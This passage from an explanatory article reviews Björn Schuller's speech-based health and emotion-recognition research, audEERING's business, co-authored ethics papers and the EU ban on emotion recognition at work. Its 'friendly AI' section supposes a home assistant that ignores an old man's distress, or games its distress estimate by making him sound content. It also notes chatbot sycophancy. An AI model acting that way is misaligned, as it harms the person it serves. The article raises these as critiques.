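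This study is the most direct test of the self-screening idea that Schuller had promoted three years earlier, and its results largely contradict that idea. To his credit, he is a co-author. Coppock and colleagues also recommend that researchers publish how they recruited people and measure what audio adds to existing methods, advice that applies well beyond Covid-19.

### Heart failure

The voice may be more useful for following one patient over time, since each person then serves as their own comparison. Triantafyllopoulos, Mayr and colleagues (2026) tried this with patients whose heart failure had suddenly worsened, in a pilot study that Schuller co-authored, *Speech analysis for acute decompensated heart failure*. In this condition fluid can build up in the lungs and vocal folds, so there is a physical reason to expect the voice to change.

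An early warning would be valuable. Doctors ask heart patients to weigh themselves daily because retained fluid adds weight, but in one earlier study only about 30% of patients had gained weight in the week before they went into hospital.

The researchers recorded 22 patients at University Hospital Augsburg, once within 48 hours of admission and again about a day before discharge. Patients held vowels and read a short fable aloud. For each patient in turn, the researchers trained a classifier on the other 21 and used it to classify that patient's recordings as coming from the first or second session, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

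Accuracy was 77% with features from the whole fable but only 52% with held vowels. However, a pilot study by another team at about the same time got its best results from vowels combined with breathing. As patients recovered, their voices became less breathy and their articulation became steadier.

With so few patients, the 77% is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 89%. No single feature differed significantly between the two states after correction for the number of features tested. When the researchers scored individual phrases, accuracy ranged from 0% for some patients to 100% for others.

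Two features of the design also make the task easier than home monitoring would be. The researchers rescaled each patient's measurements using recordings from both admission and discharge. A home-monitoring app would have no recording from after treatment when it needed to warn the patient, so it would need earlier recordings from a time when the patient was well. The discharge recording always came second, so patients had already read the fable once and were probably calmer. The pilot can't separate such effects from the heart's recovery.

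The study included no healthy participants and no patients with other illnesses. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had seen similar changes in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease, and they ask whether their method detects heart failure or just how ill someone is. They call the study exploratory and want larger ones at several hospitals. The authors' affiliations show no link to audEERING apart from Schuller's own role there.

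A pilot like this shows that an idea is worth pursuing. Before doctors could rely on the system, it would have to work on recordings from hospitals that had no part in its training. Even an accurate alarm might not help patients. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to give it to some patients and not others, and compare how many in each group return to hospital.

### Depression

A speech model for depression can perform much worse at a new clinic than in its pilot. In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (2026), a team that did not include Schuller tested a speech model on 39 people from a second clinic. The AUC had been 0.93 in the team's earlier single-site study. At the new clinic it was 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a standard questionnaire. The model caught 95% of the depressed people but correctly identified only 32% of the others as not depressed.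 These figures are rough because the sample was small, but the drop in AUC is hard to dismiss.

Small samples and weak labels are common in this field. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, a review from September 2026, included only studies that used clinical diagnoses, and the median sample was still only 118 people. Many other researchers use a questionnaire score as the label. A system trained on those scores learns to predict questionnaire answers, which people could give directly.

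Schuller's group has studied whether systems trained in one setting work in another. He is a co-author of *Cross-Corpus Depression Detection in Semi-Structured Clinical Interviews*, which Sadeghi and colleagues presented at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in October 2026. "Cross-corpus" means researchers train a system on one collection of recordings and test it on another, with different speakers and usually different rooms and microphones. A system that relies on the sound of one clinic's interview room should fail such a test.

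Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025) also worked across collections and languages in *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*. Schuller and researchers from audEERING were co-authors. Many people with multiple sclerosis are also depressed, but the disease itself can slow or slur speech, so a program that treats slow speech as a sign of depression could mistake a neurological symptom for low mood.

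The most ambitious aim is to find people at risk before they become ill. Scherer, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Using voice analysis as an early indicator of risk for depression*, studied young adults in ECoWeB, a European project on online programmes to prevent depression. *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing* published the journal version in November 2026. Participants in four countries described aloud the emotions they had felt on a particular day. According to the preprint's abstract, Scherer and colleagues found several significant acoustic differences, especially in how vocal energy was spread over low and high frequencies. They consider this encouraging because young adults are less likely to show the usual risk factors, such as bad life experiences.

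A significant difference between two groups is far from enough for a working test, because the groups can differ on average while most of their voices overlap. In that case, researchers can tell little about any one person from their voice. To call the sign "early", researchers would also need to record people who are well and wait to see which of them become depressed.

In October 2026 MCML promoted a film about Schuller's research with the claim that "your voice can reveal early signs of serious diseases". The heart failure pilot does not support the claim about early signs, because all its patients were already in hospital. The differences in the young adults' voices are at most a reason for further research.

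Three of the young-adult study's five authors worked for audEERING, and a fourth, Schuller, co-founded the company, so they stand to gain from the findings. This doesn't make the acoustic differences wrong, but it is a good reason to want a team without a commercial interest to do the follow-up.

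## audEERING and Schuller's views on the ethics of emotion recognition

### From university spin-off to robotics subsidiary

Schuller founded audEERING in 2012 with Dagmar Schuller, Florian Eyben and Martin Wöllmer. Eyben and Wöllmer had begun openSMILE with him at TUM, where he supervised their doctorates. The four started part-time, with €7,500 in capital and no outside investors, according to Munich Startup's *Intelligent language analysis will enable social human-machine interaction*, an interview with Dagmar Schuller from about 2018. She said revenue had at least doubled every year from 2013 to 2017. The company had 24 employees at the time and more than 70 by March 2025.

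In 2013 audEERING acquired the rights to openSMILE's code from TUM, and it has maintained the program since. Anyone can read the code and use it free for research or personal purposes, but commercial users need a paid licence. "Source-available" is therefore a more accurate term than the common "open source" for versions released since 2013, because an open-source licence would allow commercial use too.

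The company's main product, devAIce, analyses voices and background sounds. Customers can build it into their own apps and devices or send recordings to it over the internet. Agile Robots (2025) names L'Oréal, Daimler and the market research firm Ipsos among the customers. Games are another use. In slides for a 2025 keynote, Schuller showed a virtual-reality game in which an enraged voice does more damage and a relaxed one helps the player recover faster.

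Doll (2025) reported in *Agile Robots acquires Audeering* that the Danish group GN invested in audEERING and withdrew in 2023. In March 2025 Agile Robots, a Munich company that automates factories, announced that it had bought a majority stake in audEERING, without disclosing the price. Agile Robots has more than 2,300 employees and wants robots that respond to how people speak as well as to what they say.

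Some biographies call Schuller audEERING's "co-founding CEO" and others call him its chief scientific officer. The first title may refer to the early years, because by about 2018 Dagmar Schuller was chief executive and he was chief scientific officer. She was still chief executive at the time of the sale. It is less clear whether he has kept a post there. *Empathy in Silicon* (2025), the Institute of Digital Games' announcement of a talk he was to give that June, describes him only as a co-founder.

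### More than 50 emotions, at "human level accuracy"

In the interview with Munich Startup, Dagmar Schuller said audEERING's software could identify more than 50 emotions from a few seconds of audio. Doll gave the same number in 2025. The benchmarks Björn Schuller has published with colleagues have far fewer classes, with five in the robot-dog test and four in the podcast test, and even the best systems make many mistakes on them. With 50 emotions, many would sound alike, and human raters would probably agree less often about which one they heard.

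A company could reach 50 by measuring arousal and valence and naming each small region of the resulting map, with "irritated" next to "angry", for example. If audEERING does this, its claim depends on how accurate the two measurements are. The CCC scores that Wagner and colleagues reached on podcasts correspond to typical errors of roughly 0.7 standard deviations of the raters' scores for arousal and 0.8 for valence. Giving every clip the average score would produce an error of 1. A system this imprecise can separate broad areas of the map, but it can't reliably tell 50 regions apart.

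Agile Robots' claim that audEERING's system identifies arousal and valence "at human level accuracy" is more plausible, since human listeners often disagree. Researchers could test it by asking a new listener to rate the same clips and checking whether the system or the listener comes closer to the other raters' average. The CCC scores alone aren't enough to establish this. Even a system that passed would only match people at judging how a speaker sounds.

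In *Ethics and Good Practice in Computational Paralinguistics* (2020), Batliner, Hantke and Schuller warned against this kind of claim and called for "truth-in-advertising". They consider it misleading to announce that a system can detect something without explaining whom the data represent and how directly the measurements relate to it. They also argue that matching the human error rate is not enough when a system makes instant decisions about individuals, because its mistakes may be more serious than a person's.

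Simone Hantke worked for audEERING, and Schuller listed the company among his affiliations. The 2025 announcement therefore falls short of a standard that two of audEERING's people had published. The wording came from the buyer, so this doesn't make Schuller responsible for it.

### What the co-authored ethics papers recommend

Schuller wrote most of his work on ethics with other people, so it is a less reliable guide to his own opinions than his talks are. The paper with Batliner and Hantke probably comes closest to his own views, because it has only three authors and he had been working with Batliner for more than a decade.

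Batliner and colleagues argue that the methods are neutral and that the harm depends on how they are used. Software that detects a caller's anger can help a call centre respond and can help its agents during training, but they call it "highly critical" to use the results in decisions about employment. An agent may lose a job because of a wrong result, and even a correct one may violate the agent's privacy. An insurer or employer could also use voice analysis to turn away people who sound ill, which they say can be unethical even if the diagnosis is right. They find no scientific evidence for the accuracy claimed by companies that sell voice-based personality tests for hiring.

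They also criticize a project Schuller coordinated, the ASC-Inclusion game for autistic children. The children imitated emotions performed by actors, and it is hard to say what should count as a correct attempt. The critics warn that the software could leave a child more isolated if it rewarded awkward expressions. Parents in the Emotiplay trial reported the opposite effect, but from the game as a whole.

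They also warn of what they call the "Closed World Fallacy". A system may separate people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people in an experiment, then do much worse in screening the public, where people with depression, Alzheimer's or other conditions that affect speech may sound similar. The UK Covid-19 study later showed how serious this problem can be.

Culture can cause similar errors. One team detected conflict from a single measurement, how much speakers talk over each other, and beat a system with 6,373 features by three percentage points. But Batliner and colleagues point out that overlapping speech can show interest in what they call the "Latin" style of conversation, while people in some Asian cultures generally avoid it as impolite. A detector trained on English-language debates could mistake a friendly conversation elsewhere for a quarrel.

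*AI-Based Emotion Recognition* (Latif, Ali and colleagues, 2022), on which Schuller was the fifth of six authors, is more enthusiastic. It lists the technology's promises, including monitoring patients and drivers, screening job candidates, tracking employees' stress and performance, and helping police detect lies. The dangers it lists include manipulation, bias and the inference of private feelings without consent.

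Their main remedy is consent. An organisation should get a person's written agreement before storing their voice or face data, ask again before using it for a new purpose, and let people withdraw. People should also be able to see, correct and delete their data. An audit trail should record where the data came from and who agreed to what. They also oppose fully automated decisions based on emotion recognition, but accept its use as an aid to human judgement.

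Consent is a weak protection at work, however, because an employee or job applicant can't easily refuse. Another rule is hard to reconcile with Schuller's research. Latif and colleagues say an organisation must not use an emotion recognition system to determine anyone's age, gender or disability, but estimating a speaker's age was a goal of both Schuller's iHEARu project and the 2010 competition. Latif and colleagues may have meant the rule only for commercial operators, but they don't explain why researchers should build systems that operators must not use.

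The two papers also conflict on lie detection. Batliner and colleagues reject the use of speech-based lie detectors in court because an error there could do too much harm, and they doubt that lie detectors work at all. Two years later, Schuller was an author of a paper that presented lie detection as a benefit to police. His 2016 competition had also included a deception task. These papers don't make his own opinion on lie detection clear.

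### TEQUILA

The third set of recommendations concerns digital mental health, such as therapy apps, chatbots and devices that track mood. *Digital interventions in mental health* (Löchner, Carlbring et al., 2025) summarises them in the acronym TEQUILA. Schuller, the third of five authors, also included TEQUILA in his keynote, which is good evidence that he endorses it.

| Principle | What the authors ask for |
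|---|---|
| Trust | Private and secure data, and fair, transparent algorithms that can withstand attacks and misuse |
| Evidence | Clinical research that shows a measurable benefit, with proper control groups |
| Quality | Regulators who keep checking a tool while people are using it |
| Usability | Tools that suit people of different cultures and those with little digital experience |
| Interest | Priority for users' interests, including consent and clarity about who pays for a tool and who gets its data |
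| Liability | Legal answers about who is responsible for an AI system's diagnoses and treatment |
| Accreditation | Human oversight, and boards that approve "Dr AI" |

Evidence is the most demanding of the seven. Löchner and colleagues cite a finding that only about 2% of publicly available apps for wellbeing and stress had published evidence that they worked. They want researchers to compare an app with a digital placebo, which gives people something to use but leaves out the treatment. In schizophrenia research, many apps showed no benefit once trials included a digital control group. Löchner and colleagues also cite criticism that waiting-list comparisons, like the one in the Emotiplay trial, can exaggerate an effect.

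The TEQUILA paper illustrates what could go wrong with an invented future patient called Omega. Her mental health app keeps misreading her emotions and suggesting useless exercises, while her brain implant sends data to other companies. TEQUILA's seven principles cover both problems but set no thresholds, such as how often an app may misread a patient before it should come off the market.

### Emotion models and "friendly" AI

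Schuller has also suggested that emotion could help make AI safe. In the 2025 keynote, he asked, "Emotion = Friendly AI?" Friendly AI is an older term for AI that reliably acts in people's interests. He listed three things a model of emotion might do inside an AI system: represent how the system's actions affect others, model empathic concern, and guide the system's behaviour with internal "values".

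He distinguishes between systems that only recognise or display emotion and systems in which something like emotion affects how they work. In the second kind, emotion could raise an alarm, direct attention or help choose an action. Researchers have already tried parts of this by training game-playing agents with rewards based on emotional arousal and by building networks that are more likely to memorise surprising information.

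Suppose a home assistant is told to cut an elderly man's heating bill. It has two plans, and its emotion model predicts how much distress each would cause. The assistant scores each plan as the money saved minus the predicted distress times a weight *w*.

| Plan (invented numbers) | Saving | Predicted distress | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the heating off at night | 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
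| Turn it down slightly | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

With a weight of 1, the assistant chooses the gentler plan. With a weight of 0, it turns the heating off, even though it predicts the man's distress just as accurately. The main weakness of Schuller's suggestion is that an emotion model can predict what people will feel, but something else has to make the system give weight to those feelings. Doing that reliably is the hard part of alignment. A fraudster also benefits from knowing how a victim feels, and Latif and colleagues list manipulation first among the dangers.

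Even with a positive weight, a system that estimates distress from the man's voice can improve its score by getting him to sound content, whether or not he is warm.

On the slide, Schuller cites *Towards Friendly AI* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), a review of which he is the last author. The review gives the idea only limited support. It deals with recognising people's emotions rather than building emotion models into an AI system, and it acknowledges that affective computing focuses more on interaction than on deeper alignment with human values.

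Schuller also showed the audience that ChatGPT, when asked whether inner emotion models would make sense for it, said yes and added that they could improve alignment. This is very weak evidence, because chatbots tend to agree with ideas suggested in the question. But the idea is worth testing, for instance by comparing how two otherwise identical agents treat people when only one has an emotion model.

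### The EU's ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as the voice or face, in workplaces and education. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a legal analysis from March 2025, explains that the ban applies to both employers and the companies that sell the systems, and covers everything from recruitment to dismissal.

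Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions under the Act, so a system may warn a pilot who is getting tired. It may also detect an obvious expression such as a smile, as long as it doesn't infer what the person feels. But the European Commission's draft guidelines say that employers can't use the medical exception for general monitoring of stress, burnout or depression.

The Act's scientific reasons for caution are that emotion recognition systems have limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. In other words, they make too many mistakes, the same expression can accompany different emotions, and what works for one group of people may fail for another. According to the analysis, employers' power over their workers also makes errors and intrusions more harmful.

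Schuller and his co-authors accept much of this criticism in two papers but recommend different remedies. Batliner and colleagues object mainly to using the results against employees. Latif and colleagues rely heavily on consent, but the ban has no exception for workers who consent. Both papers predate the ban, so they don't show what Schuller thinks of it.

The ban's effect on a company like audEERING depends on the customer. A call centre in the EU may analyse a caller's emotions, but not those of the agent who answers. Games and most market research fall outside the ban. Factory robots, the new owner's main business, are more of a problem, because a robot that inferred a worker's frustration from her voice would seem to be illegal in the EU unless it did so for safety or medical reasons.

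Many critics want wider limits. Civil society groups and data protection authorities called for a general ban while the EU was drafting the law. The researcher Podoletz, whom Latif and colleagues cite, wants to keep emotional AI out of public spaces because it would extend police surveillance and could help authoritarian governments. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, worries that companies will claim their products only detect expressions while using them to infer feelings.

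Others in the industry think the ban already goes too far. Blueskeye, another emotion-recognition company, calls the ban in education "a shame" in its blog post *Ethics in Affective Computing*, because research suggests the technology could safely do good there. The case for permitted uses is strongest when people choose to use a system, see the results themselves and can ignore them, as in a game or when practising a speech. It is much weaker for shoppers, who may not know that a shop is analysing them. The EU's ban does not protect them, so the critics who want wider limits have the better argument on this point.

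### Researcher and founder

Schuller's academic and commercial work overlapped from the start. Two of his doctoral students became his business partners in audEERING, which took over openSMILE, a program they had written at the university. Researchers became familiar with openSMILE by entering his competitions, while businesses had to pay audEERING to use it.

His papers don't disclose this interest consistently. Batliner and colleagues give his audEERING affiliation and list avoiding conflicts of interest as a research principle. Latif and colleagues give only his university posts, although they close by saying that their guidelines should build customers' trust and help the technology grow profitably. Löchner and colleagues declare no conflicts of interest in a paper published a month after the sale to Agile Robots. This may be correct, since the sale announcement doesn't show whether he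 kept any shares.

None of this proves that money influenced his conclusions. He also co-wrote the Covid-19 study and the replication of 15 years of emotion recognition, and neither helps a company sell voice analysis. Still, a founder has more to gain from guidelines than from a ban, and readers of his ethics papers should be able to take that into account. They could do so easily if each of his papers on emotion recognition listed audEERING and any shares he still holds.
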